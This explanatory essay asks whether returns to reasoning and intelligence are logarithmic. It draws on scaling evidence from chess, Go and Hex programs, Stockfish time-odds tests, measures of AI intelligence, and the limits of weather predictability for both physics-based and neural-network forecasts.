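# Are returns to reasoning and intelligence logarithmic?

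## What logarithmic returns are and why the output scale matters

Returns to an activity are logarithmic when each doubling of the input adds the same amount to the output. Each improvement of a given size therefore takes twice as much additional input as the one before. Researchers have reported this pattern, or something close to it, for chess programs, factories, scientific fields and the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Whether reasoning and intelligence in general follow it is an open question. If they do, a reasoner with a thousand times its rival's thinking time is ahead by only about ten times the gain from one doubling, since a thousand is roughly ten doublings; if they don't, the gap could be far larger.

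Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI and human reasoning, asked a narrow version of the question in *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning?*, posted to the discussion forum LessWrong on 30 July 2025. He asked how much thinking harder improves a decision about what to do next when the thinker gets no new observations. His intuition was that a plan made in one second is probably weak, one made in five minutes might be reasonable, and one made in a day is better still. He expected the returns to have shrunk badly by the end of a year, and a century of thought to barely improve on the year. Anyone with that much time would usually do better to collect data.

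The ban on new data matters because a scientist who improves a theory over ten years has done plenty of observing as well as thinking. Sourbut let the thinker work for longer on one chain of thought, as well as run many attempts in parallel. This is more generous than allowing only parallel attempts, because a single thinker with enough time can always work through those one after another. He also wondered whether "improvement" in reasoning is too vague to support any answer, and that worry is hard to dismiss.

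### Four shapes of return

The table gives one example of each of four ways output can grow with input. All four formulas start at 1 and reach 2 when the input has grown tenfold, so the differences show up only after that.

| Shape | Example (x is the input) | Input 1 | Input 10 | Input 100 | Input 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | x^0.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| Logarithmic | 1 + log₁₀ x | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
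| Square root of the logarithm | 1 + √(log₁₀ x) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Bounded | 3 − 2x^−0.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Under a power law, each doubling of the input multiplies the output by the same factor, here about 1.23. An exponent of one means output is proportional to input, and an exponent below one means diminishing returns. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling adds a fixed amount instead. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expressed this as a benefit proportional to log(R) plus a constant, where R is the resources invested.

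The square root of the logarithm grows more slowly still. For example, if a reasoner draws many candidate plans of normally distributed quality and keeps the best, the expected quality of that plan grows roughly this way with the number drawn. Bounded returns approach a ceiling. In the table the ceiling is 3, and each tenfold increase in input closes half of the remaining gap. A thinker gets bounded returns when each line of inquiry is worth half as much as the last, because the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never exceeds 2.

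The last two rows are nearly identical up to an input of 1,000. At an input of a million they differ (3.4 and 3.0), but few real datasets span six orders of magnitude, and real data are noisy. So a logarithm fitted to inputs that vary by a factor of a few hundred is decent evidence about that range but rather poor evidence about what happens far beyond it.

If y = a + b·log₂ x, then x = 2^((y − a)/b), so the input needed grows exponentially with the output wanted. In the table, raising output from 4 to 8 takes about ten times the input under the power law and ten thousand times the input under the logarithm. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that computer scientists usually treat needing exponentially more input for linear gains as a sign that a problem is intractable, at least by the method in use. Under a power law, the input needed grows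 only polynomially, which sounds much more manageable.

A power law doesn't always give better returns than a logarithm. With an exponent of 0.05, doubling the output takes twenty doublings of the input, a factor of about a million, and the curve x^0.05 doesn't overtake the table's logarithm until the input has grown by a factor of about 10^30. The logarithm gives more output for any quantity of computers, money or researchers that people could assemble. A curve's family determines how it behaves in the limit, but the constants often matter more before then.

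When returns are logarithmic, exponential growth in the input produces linear growth in the output. If the input grows tenfold every year, the output in the table's second row rises by exactly 1 every year. Someone who looked only at the output would see steady progress and no sign that the input was multiplying. If the input instead grows by a fixed amount each year, the gains shrink, and going from ten units to eleven adds only about 0.04. No input can grow tenfold every year forever, so the steady progress must eventually end, though possibly not for a long time. A method that does the same work with a third of the input adds log₁₀ 3, or about 0.48, but only once, so sustaining that pace requires finding more such methods.

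Logarithmic returns are easy to miss on a chart. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord describes a kind of graph that AI companies have started publishing, with performance on an ordinary vertical axis and computation on a logarithmic horizontal one. On these graphs, logarithmic returns appear as a rising straight line, which looks like healthy progress. Most readers know logarithmic axes from charts of computer chips over time, where the logarithm is on the vertical axis and the same straight line means exponential growth, which is nearly the opposite of logarithmic returns.

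### From resources to intelligence, and from intelligence to results

Claims about returns to intelligence often conflate two relationships. The first is how much smarter a system gets with more computation, data or thinking time. The second is how much added intelligence improves results in the world, such as profits, cures or military victories. Either relationship can be logarithmic when the other is not.

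Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a claim about each in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that the intelligence of an AI model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to ...". He also claimed that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential, and concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. His company depends on that investment, so the second claim should have independent support. But the two claims are consistent. Suppose intelligence rises by one point with each tenfold increase in resources, as in the table's logarithmic row, and each extra point multiplies results by ten. Then results grow in direct proportion to resources, without diminishing returns. If each point multiplies results by more than ten, a bigger budget produces more per dollar than a smaller one.

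Forethought's essay is scathing about how poorly model quality rises with spending, but it takes seriously the possibility that financial returns rise fast enough with quality to make up for this. That would explain why a handful of companies each invest as much as they possibly can. The essay argues only that this could be true, and showing that it is true would take data on the value of models of different quality.

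The second conversion, from intelligence to results, can also yield little. Ord notes in a later paper, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to learn new facts, could lose a game in which the other side starts far ahead, and might fail to predict a chaotic system. If results grew only with the logarithm of intelligence, and intelligence with the logarithm of resources, the thousandfold increase in resources that takes intelligence from 1 to 4 in the table would take results from 1 to 1.6.

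The answer may differ between tasks. In the comments on *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a 2026 LessWrong post, one reader suggested that returns to intelligence within the human range run from sublinear to exponential, and that some tasks are impossible below a certain level. The post's author agreed that the returns are hard to estimate, and added that the first minds able to solve a new class of problems would probably find easy gains there, so an advance could be worth much more early on than once everybody has it.

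### The same progress on three scales

Suppose that each doubling of a program's computing time doubles its odds of answering an exam question correctly. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, taken here to base 2.

| Computing time | Percent correct | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 67 | 2 | 1 |
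| 4 | 80 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 89 | 8 | 3 |
| 16 | 94 | 16 | 4 |
| 32 | 97 | 32 | 5 |

The three columns describe the same program on different scales. In the percent column, the gain from each doubling of computing time shrinks, from 17 points to 13, 9, 5 and 3. The odds double from row to row, exactly in proportion to computing time, so they show no diminishing returns. The log-odds rise by one with each doubling, so on that scale returns are logarithmic.

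The starting point also matters. If the program had begun at odds of 1 to 32, its percentages would have been 3, 6, 11, 20, 33 and 50, which look like accelerating returns. Plotted against the number of doublings, the full curve is an S with a nearly straight middle, where the steps from 20 to 80 percent are 13, 17, 17 and 13 points. Forethought's article on log-x charts finds this shape in experiments where researchers ran a language model many times on each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The scores rose roughly in a straight line from about 20 to about 80 percent and bent outside that range. "Logarithmic returns" is a fair summary of only the middle of such a curve.

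Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) separates two difficulties in measuring intelligence. People disagree about what the word means and how to weigh different abilities. But even if everyone agreed on a ranking of all AI systems from least to most intelligent, Ord argues, it would still be very unclear what numbers to attach to the ranks. Chess players' Elo ratings, for example, are logarithms of a measure of strength, so steady progress in Elo is exponential progress in the odds of winning. Engineers often record the mean time between failures. For the exam program, this would be the average number of questions per wrong answer, which goes to infinity as its percentage score approaches 100. A graph of it could rise without limit even if the program had only stopped making mistakes on one kind of exam.

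The choice of scale also matters in the long run. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) proves that the gap between developers' models eventually closes on any bounded metric, even if the gap in their spending grows exponentially. The paper calls such metrics "meek" and those on which the gap need not close "mighty". Suppose two developers of the exam program both start at 50 percent, and one doubles its computing time every year while the other quadruples it. After one year they score 67 and 80 percent. After ten years both are above 99.9 percent, and a customer who cares about the percentage would hardly notice the difference. In log-odds, however, the lead has grown from one unit after the first year to ten. Whether the slower developer should worry depends on how much harm one error in a thousand would do, which can't be determined from the mathematics.

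### Choosing a scale

Even if the intelligence scale is arbitrary, we can still say something about returns to intelligence. Suppose resources produce intelligence and intelligence produces profit. Relabelling the intelligence scale changes the apparent shape of both conversions, but the changes cancel, so the relation between resources and profit stays the same. Altman's two claims, for example, each depend on how one scores intelligence, but their combined implication for how much a dollar of computing earns does not. Most available data, however, cover only test scores, not profit.

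Before claiming that returns are logarithmic, we therefore need to know what the input is, what the output is, and whether there is a reason to prefer that output scale that doesn't depend on how the curve looks when plotted on it. The best reason is usually that the scale tracks something people value. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* argues that it must do so before anyone can draw conclusions from the size of a gap. Cost per unit is a good scale for a factory because the owner cares about money. Percent correct is a good scale if each question matters separately and equally, but a poor one if the answers form a chain in which one error ruins the whole. In such a chain, raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent, a gain of less than one point, increases the number of steps a reasoner can take before the risk of a mistake reaches 10 percent from about 10 to about 105.

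The 2026 LessWrong post *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* argues that the logarithm of effective compute is the most natural measure of intelligence, though it grants that any scale that preserves the ranking is formally valid. Effective compute is the computation spent on training a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Scores on AI tests trace symmetrical S-curves of fairly similar width when plotted against that logarithm, and most go from low to high within half an order of magnitude to two orders of magnitude. On a linear scale, the curves would be lopsided, with widths roughly proportional to the compute.

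A commenter objected that people build these tests to be hard but not too hard, and stop using them once models score near the top, so the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. The author replied that the logarithmic scale still gives the simplest description. That seems right, but simplicity is a reason to put the *input* on a logarithmic axis, and it doesn't show that equal steps along that axis are equal amounts of intelligence. If intelligence is defined as the logarithm of effective compute, then it grows logarithmically with effective compute by definition.

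The post's second argument is more independent. Some psychologists score IQ tests with item response theory, which fits an S-curve to each question to show how the chance of a right answer rises with the test-taker's ability. According to the post, going from a 10 percent chance of success to a 90 percent chance takes about 50 IQ points on a typical question, and about one order of magnitude of effective compute on a typical AI test. Equating the two gives roughly 50 IQ points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. The author allows anything from 25 to 100 points, and says that, as far as they can tell, nobody has properly run the experiment needed to determine the number.

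At 50 points per tenfold increase in resources, going from an IQ of 100 to an IQ of 1,000 would take 18 orders of magnitude. This estimate assumes that the width of a curve for AI models measures the same thing as the width of a curve for people. Good data on human IQ also run out at about 145, so an IQ of 1,000 has no meaning apart from the extrapolation. Even an exact exchange rate would cover only the conversion of resources into intelligence, and we still wouldn't know what a mind with an IQ of 300 could accomplish in a week.

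## Chess and Go programs: computing power and playing strength

Board games are convenient for studying logarithmic returns because a few thousand games between two programs show which one is stronger and by how much. Chess and Go also have long records. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, assembled those records to estimate the contribution of faster machines to better play.

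Playing strength is measured here in Elo points, the units of the rating system that chess federations use. A player's expected score against an opponent depends only on the gap between their ratings. A player rated 242 points above an opponent should score about 80 percent, counting a draw as half a win.

The chess data run from a program that Alex Bernstein wrote for an IBM mainframe in 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and later ratings come from the World Computer Chess Championship, because people could no longer compete. Across 31 observations, each tenfold increase in the number of positions examined per second was associated with 242 more Elo points (standard error 16). Usable Go data begin in 1990. Across 104 observations, each tenfold increase in arithmetic operations per second was associated with 246 more points (standard error 24).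 The engineers behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had assumed a similar gain of 200 points per tenfold increase in speed when they planned their hardware.

Computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings and 49 percent in Go. Programmers were also inventing better methods over the same decades, and a regression that includes only computing power attributes to hardware any improvement that arrived at the same time. The percentages therefore can't be read as hardware's share of the progress. The paper's conclusion partly reflects this, since it attributes the progress to computing power together with the changes in algorithms needed to use it.

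Two quantities that both rise for sixty years will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim mainly on experiments by engineers in these fields, which showed directly that more computation improves performance. They add that the owners of these machines spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing, which they would be unlikely to do if it didn't help. They acknowledge that the case is weaker for chess after 1997, when spending on hardware fell.

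In an appendix, they test whether changes in computing power go with changes in rating. The relationship is clear for Go, at 209 points per tenfold increase in computing power. For chess the estimate drops to 93 points, with a standard error of 55, and computing power accounts for only 3 percent of the variation. They call this a strenuous test, because designers may need time to exploit new hardware. The typical error in the chess regression is also nearly 1,800 points, so the result is weak evidence either way. Experiments that hold the program fixed and vary only the computation are better evidence, and game programmers have run many of them.

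### Why looking further ahead is expensive

A traditional chess program looks ahead through possible moves and evaluates the positions it reaches. If each player has b moves available on every turn, there are b^d positions after d turns. With ten moves per turn, the program evaluates 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six ahead. Chess and Go branch faster than this. After one move by each side, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has about 130,000.

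Programs avoid much of this work with a method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees it an even position. It starts on a second move and finds that the opponent's first reply wins a knight. It can drop the second move, since the opponent's other replies can't make that move any better. Pruning doesn't change which move the program chooses. Pruning helps most when the program tries the best moves first, which cuts the number of final positions to about twice b^(d/2) for even d.

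| Turns ahead | Positions without pruning (b = 10) | Positions with the best possible pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 19 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 199 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1,999 |
| 8 | 100,000,000 | 19,999 |

Pruning greatly reduces the work, but the work still grows exponentially with the number of turns the program looks ahead. Without pruning, two extra turns multiply the work by 100, so a tenfold increase in computing power lets the program look one turn further. With pruning, two extra turns multiply it by about 10, so the same increase lets the program look two turns further.

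Modern programs lower the base much more. Stockfish, a free program and one of the strongest in the world, combines alpha-beta search with a neural network that judges positions, according to SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, a description of a computer speed test. The Stockfish wiki page *Useful data* lists how many positions each version examined in one search from the starting position. Going from depth 20 to depth 30 multiplied that number by 32 for Stockfish 10 and by 10 for Stockfish 17, or about 1.42 and 1.26 per level of depth. These versions also skip moves that look bad without proving they are bad, so a given depth doesn't mean quite the same thing in each. The number of positions still grows exponentially with depth, despite decades of work on reducing that growth.

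The game tree explains why search depth grows with the logarithm of computing power. For Elo to grow this way too, each extra turn of depth must add about the same number of points. With the best possible pruning in the table, a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power would mean about 121 points per turn. The structure of game trees doesn't guarantee that this value stays constant, so the evidence for that has to come from playing results.

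### From Elo points to odds

In the Elo system, player i's expected score against player j is 1/(1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)), where r is a rating. This formula is based on the Bradley-Terry model, in which each player has a strength γ and player i's expected score is γ_i/(γ_i + γ_j). *Two AI Metrics Diverged* compares this to a lottery in which each player holds γ tickets and a single draw picks the winner. The two formulas are equivalent because r = 400 log₁₀ γ.

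A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies strength by 10^(242/400), or about 4. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points, strength grows as roughly the 0.6 power of computing power. Doubling the computing power multiplies the odds by about 1.5, so a program with twice the computing power of an otherwise equal opponent should score about 60 percent. Returns on this scale follow a power law, but they still diminish, because doubling the computing power less than doubles the odds.

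In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord makes his point about Elo in response to papers that contrast chess with other fields by saying that chess programs improve only linearly over time. That is roughly true in Elo but not in odds, and he thinks it is unclear which description is better. The same objection applies to the main result of Thompson and colleagues. They contrast the power laws that economists usually assume with their own finding that linear gains need exponentially more computing power, but their chess and Go results are power laws when measured in odds. Thompson later co-wrote *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which describes them as power laws.

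The 2022 paper also fits a power law to the Elo ratings and gets an exponent of about 0.05. That exponent depends on where the Elo scale puts its zero, which is arbitrary, so it is not a fact about chess. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every predicted result unchanged. But a tenfold increase in computing power that had taken a program from 2,000 to 2,242 would now take it from 3,000 to 3,242, and the exponent would drop to 0.03.

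Which scale is more useful depends on the opponent. In July 2021 the best chess program had a rating of 3,547, 665 points above the highest rating any person has reached. If ratings from computer and human events are comparable, which is only roughly true, the program should score about 98 percent against that person. Another 242 points would raise this to 99.5 percent, which hardly matters. Against a program of its own strength, the same improvement would raise its score from 50 to 80 percent.

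### Programs that teach themselves

Historically, computers and programs improved at the same time. Jones (2021) separated the two in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* by using one method to train about 200 neural networks to play Hex, varying their size and training time. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens, and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. The game has no draws, and its difficulty is easy to adjust by changing the board size, which Jones varied from 3×3 to 9×9.

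The method was AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017. Given a position, a neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search then uses those suggestions to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The program uses this search to play games against itself, and the network learns from those games. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats without any human games.

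Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and had the snapshots for each board size play one another, 1,024 games per pairing. He fixed the top of the rating scale with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. As training computation increased, the best available rating stayed flat near random play, then rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of computation, by about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase, and flattened again at perfect play. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. Jones assumed the same slope for all board sizes when fitting the curves, but curves fitted to the small boards also predicted results on the larger ones well.

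Andy Jones found that in the board game Hex, a program with twice its opponent's training computation won about two-thirds of its games. A simple model gives the same figure. Each player draws one random number per unit of computation, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time.

This is the same process as keeping the best of many candidate plans. The expected quality of the best plan can grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number drawn, but the odds of beating a rival who draws from the same pool grow in direct proportion to that number. The model has no game tree, so logarithmic returns in Elo don't require one.

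Jones said that, on his evidence, the match could only be called a lucky coincidence, and it looks weaker in other games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to line up four or five pieces. They rated 1,326 Connect Four programs and 714 Pentago programs. The random-number model requires strength to grow as training computation to the power of exactly 1. Neumann and Gros found an exponent of 0.55 in both games and calculated one of about 1.3 for Jones's Hex data. They couldn't explain the difference, but suggested that it might come from the games themselves or from the way Jones varied the shape of his networks.

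| Game and input | Elo per tenfold increase | Odds multiplied by | Score with double the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Deep Blue plan (machine speed) | 200 | 3.2 | 59% |
| Connect Four and Pentago (training) | 220 | 3.5 | 59% |
| Chess, 1957–2019 (machine speed) | 242 | 4.0 | 60% |
| Go, from 1990 (machine speed) | 246 | 4.1 | 60% |
| Hex (training) | 500 | 18 | 70% |

In all these games, Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, at least over a wide range. The slope varies by a factor of 2.5, so we couldn't infer the size of the returns in a new game just from knowing that they are logarithmic. The linear trend also ends at some point. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros compared their programs with a perfect solver and found that the trend broke only when the programs approached perfect play.

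A program can also use computation while playing, by searching more positions before each move. Jones varied this between 1 and 512 positions on the 9×9 board. For any one network, longer searches helped a lot at first and then levelled off. With ten times as much training, a program could play equally well using about a fifteenth of the playing computation, so a network that needed to search 150 positions per move could manage with about 10. Jones had expected to need much less playing computation than this to make up for reduced training. He suggested that a search needs to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across every position that might arise.

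### Draws at the top

In chess, each doubling of thinking time adds less playing strength than the last, even though programs are still far from perfect play. In Rebel13's *time odds matches*, Komodo Dragon 2.5 gained 55, 47, 44 and 34 Elo points from successive doublings of its time from one second to sixteen. In older tests in *Useful data*, multiplying Stockfish's thinking time by eight added about 390 points when it started from ten seconds per game plus a small increment per move, but only 218 when it started from a minute.

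Part of the reason is that strong players often draw. In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, one user suggested that a player above a certain quality might be able to draw against any opponent, however strong. In the test that gave 218 points, the Stockfish with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434. It won over a hundred times as often as it lost, but the draws reduced its score to 78 percent, and Elo depends only on the score. Stockfish's developers also reported that version 17.1 gained at most 20 Elo points on its predecessor while winning nearly twice as many pairs of games as it lost.

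The wiki includes data that can separate the effect of draws from a real loss of returns. Stockfish 14 played matches against Stockfish 17 in which it had between one and eight times as much time as its opponent. Each match had about 36,000 pairs of games, and in each pair the programs played both sides of the same opening. Besides Elo, the developers report a game-pair score, which is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, with extra weight for winning both games. This score ignores tied pairs. The table compares Stockfish 14's gains from having eight times as much time.

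| Openings | Measure | Gain in 10-second games | Gain in 60-second games | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | Elo | 183 | 118 | 36% |
| Unbalanced | Game-pair score | 202 | 171 | 15% |
| Balanced | Elo | 123 | 64 | 48% |
| Balanced | Game-pair score | 193 | 157 | 19% |

When the base time is six times longer, the value of extra time falls by a third to a half in Elo but by less than a fifth in the game-pair score. Draws therefore seem to explain more than half of the apparent decline. These results cover one program at two speeds, so they are modest evidence that returns in chess eventually fall below logarithmic even after accounting for draws.

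### Better programs on the same hardware

Stockfish's developers have also played successive versions against each other with equal time. In very fast games from unbalanced openings, Stockfish 15 finished 628 points above Stockfish 7. The largest gain between consecutive versions was 174 points, from version 11 to version 12, when the developers introduced a neural network to evaluate positions. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, the total gain from software is equivalent to about 400 times as much computing power. At the steeper rate Stockfish showed in short games, it is equivalent to about 30 times as much.

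The advantage of a better program can also grow with the time available. Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 to match it in ten-second games, and *Useful data* estimates that it needs sixteen times as much in one-minute games. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the largest handicap tested was eight times and Stockfish 17 was still ahead. If that figure is roughly right, a software improvement isn't equivalent to a fixed multiple of computing power, and measuring it in short games would understate its value in long ones.

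According to a comparison that Thompson and colleagues cite, a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 personal computer with a 100 MHz processor would have played at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue reached that level several years later by examining 200 million positions per second. The 12 percent of variation that Thompson and colleagues' chess regression does not attribute to computing power is therefore a poor estimate of what better programming contributed.

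## Forecasting the weather and world events

A chess program starts its search from an exact position, but weather forecasters have to start from an estimate, because there are gaps between the measurements from balloons, ground stations and satellites. The atmosphere is also chaotic, so a small difference between two states grows roughly exponentially at first, and eventually the states are no more alike than two random days from the same season.

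Suppose a forecast's error doubles every two days. A starting error e becomes e × 2^(t/2) after t days. If the forecast stops being useful once its error reaches a level E, its range is 2 log₂(E/e) days. Halving the starting error therefore adds two days to the range, whether the range was four days or fourteen. Adding ten days requires a starting error 32 times smaller, and adding twenty days requires one about a thousand times smaller.

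Finer forecasts also require more computation. A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how the air in each one changes over a short time step. Halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions gives eight times as many boxes, and smaller boxes need shorter time steps, so the computation rises about sixteenfold. Thompson and colleagues count only the factor of eight. If halving the spacing also halved the starting error, extending the forecast by two days would take sixteen times the computation, and a tenfold increase would extend it by about 1.7 days.

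That is optimistic, because a finer grid doesn't add observations. Dividing a region with one weather balloon into eight boxes still leaves it with one balloon.

Here too, the answer depends on how output is measured. In this example, the forecast range in days grows with the logarithm of computation, but the error on any given day halves with each sixteenfold increase in computation, which is a power law.

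### A day per decade

Meteorologists often test a forecast by its map of the pressure pattern about five kilometres up. They subtract the seasonal average from both the forecast map and the real one, and call the forecast useful while the correlation between the two stays above 60 percent. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that the best forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) were useful for about 7 days in the late 1980s and about 10 days by 2018, a gain of about one day per decade. Hurricane forecasts improved faster. In 2016, the US National Hurricane Center's five-day forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks had smaller errors than its two-day forecasts had in 1990.

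ECMWF's grid spacing shrank from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, or about four and a half halvings. At sixteen times the work per halving, the computing behind its forecasts grew by a factor of about 300,000.

Thompson and colleagues used records from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to compare its computing power with the error in its temperature forecasts. The average error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a fall of a third of a degree, and computing power accounted for 94 percent of the variation in error. They describe the total growth in computing power from 1956 to 2017 as nearly a trillionfold, but the annual growth rate they give, 48.2 percent, compounds to only about 26 billionfold.

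Their regressions for different lead times give an estimate of how much more computing power a longer-range forecast needs. The error rises by about half a degree for each extra day ahead, so forecasting one day further with the same accuracy takes roughly thirty times the computing power. NOAA's computing power grew by 48.2 percent a year, so an increase of that size took almost nine years. This fits the record of one extra day of range per decade quite well.

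As with chess, the regression's estimate of the effect of computing includes the effects of everything else that improved over the same years. Satellites were a large part of that, and forecasts improved most in the Southern Hemisphere, where ground stations are sparse. NOAA has more direct evidence, because its engineers can test what a machine twice as fast would add by letting a calculation that normally has to finish in one hour run for two. But the straight line can't continue indefinitely, since nine more tenfold increases in computing would bring the three-day error to zero.

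### Why there may be a limit

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that in a fluid with motions of many sizes, there is a limit to how far ahead a forecaster can predict, however precise the instruments. If errors always doubled at the same rate, precise enough instruments could extend a forecast to any date. But small motions change faster than large ones, so errors in them also grow faster. A thunderstorm can form and die in an afternoon, while a winter storm system lasts for days. Tracking smaller details confines the initial error to a smaller scale, but errors grow faster at that scale, so each further refinement extends the forecast by less.

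The calculation in lecture slides from ECMWF (2017) assumes that the time an error takes to spread from one scale to the next, twice as large, depends on the energy of the motions at that scale. If energy falls as the wavenumber (the number of waves per unit of distance) to the power −p, the times add up to a finite total whenever p is below 3. Lorenz used p = 5/3, which means each step takes about 0.63 times as long as the step at the next larger scale.

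For illustration, suppose the last step, to the largest weather systems, takes five days.

| Steps the error has to climb | Days until it reaches the largest scale | Days if every step took five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 15 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 25 |
| 10 | 13.4 | 50 |
| Unlimited | 13.5 | Unlimited |

The right-hand column shows logarithmic returns to finer observation. The middle column shows bounded returns, which are much worse. After ten steps in that column, the smallest observed details are about a thousand times smaller than the largest weather systems, and perfect knowledge of everything smaller would extend the forecast by less than four hours.

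Lorenz's own model limited forecasts to about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for storm systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar figure of two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days and extrapolated from that rate.

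Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with ECMWF's 9-kilometre model. They ran groups of ten forecasts whose starting states differed by as much as the real uncertainty in the observations, then repeated the runs with differences a tenth as large. The forecasts in the realistic groups became effectively unrelated after 10 to 12 days, and those with the smaller starting differences did so after 14 to 15 days.

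They fitted the growth of error with dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε), where ε is the error's energy as a fraction of its maximum. The α term produces ordinary exponential growth. The β term represents errors rising from small-scale motions such as thunderstorms, and it stays positive even when ε is zero. Once αε is much smaller than β, reducing the starting error further hardly helps. The table compares their estimates with what forecasters would gain if errors doubled every two days at all sizes.

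| Reduction in starting error | Extra days (Zhang and colleagues) | Extra days with constant two-day doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1 | 0.6 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 3 to 5 | 6.6 |
| About a thousandfold beyond that | Hours or minutes | 20 |

Returns are therefore close to logarithmic at today's precision, but collapse once precision improves by perhaps another factor of ten. Smaller weather systems reach their limits of predictability sooner, in under three days for features less than 200 kilometres across.

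These experiments compare a model with itself, so they measure the atmosphere's predictability limit only if the model's small-scale errors grow as real ones do. A US model with a 3-kilometre grid gave similar results, though Zhang and colleagues could run only one pair of simulations with it. Žagar and Szunyogh objected to the method and the experiments, and *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) responds to their objections. Vonich and Hakim list other, somewhat longer estimates, including 17 days for the midlatitudes and more than 20 for the tropics.

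### Forecasts by neural networks

In the 2020s, developers began training neural networks to forecast the weather from past examples, without solving the physical equations. One of these, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, learned from a reconstruction of the world's weather between 1979 and 2015. Given the two most recent states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, it predicts the state six hours later, then uses that prediction as input for the next step. DeepMind's GenCast and ECMWF's AIFS-ENS each produce many forecasts from the same starting point, which shows users how uncertain the outlook is.

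Once trained, neural networks that forecast the weather run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than modern physics-based models, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026). They have also beaten the best physics-based forecasts on common measures of accuracy at ranges up to ten days.

Nothing suggests that forecasters have converted all that speed into accuracy, which at NOAA's historical rate would cut temperature errors by 1.3 to 1.7°F. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the network Pangu-Weather stays useful for 9.3 days, by the same 60 percent test that gave ECMWF's physics model about ten. The two figures come from different forecasts, so they don't show which model is better, but they differ far less than the amounts of computing the models need to run a forecast.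 Forecasters can use the saved computing to run more forecasts. The starting error still depends on the observations, though, and the training data come from a physics-based model that fills the gaps between measurements.

The networks also lack the rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz's limit depends on. Chen and colleagues ran four recent models, including GenCast and AIFS-ENS, for five days from one date in June 2021. Errors spread realistically at large scales, but the models poorly reproduced the fast early growth at small scales.

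Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the good forecasts and the missing error growth have the same cause. The training data leave out small, fast motions, so a network learns their average effect on large weather systems without calculating the motions themselves. They tested this on a simple simulated system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times more accurately than networks given everything. Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time was useful for 9.3 days, while the version that moves one hour at a time was useful for only 2.0 days, and its small errors grew much more like those in physics-based models. The one-hour version also feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often, which may partly explain why its forecasts stop being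 useful sooner.

So ignoring detail can produce better forecasts, which is a different kind of improvement from the one the sixteenfold rule describes. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that such networks have failed to forecast extremes more severe than any in their training data.

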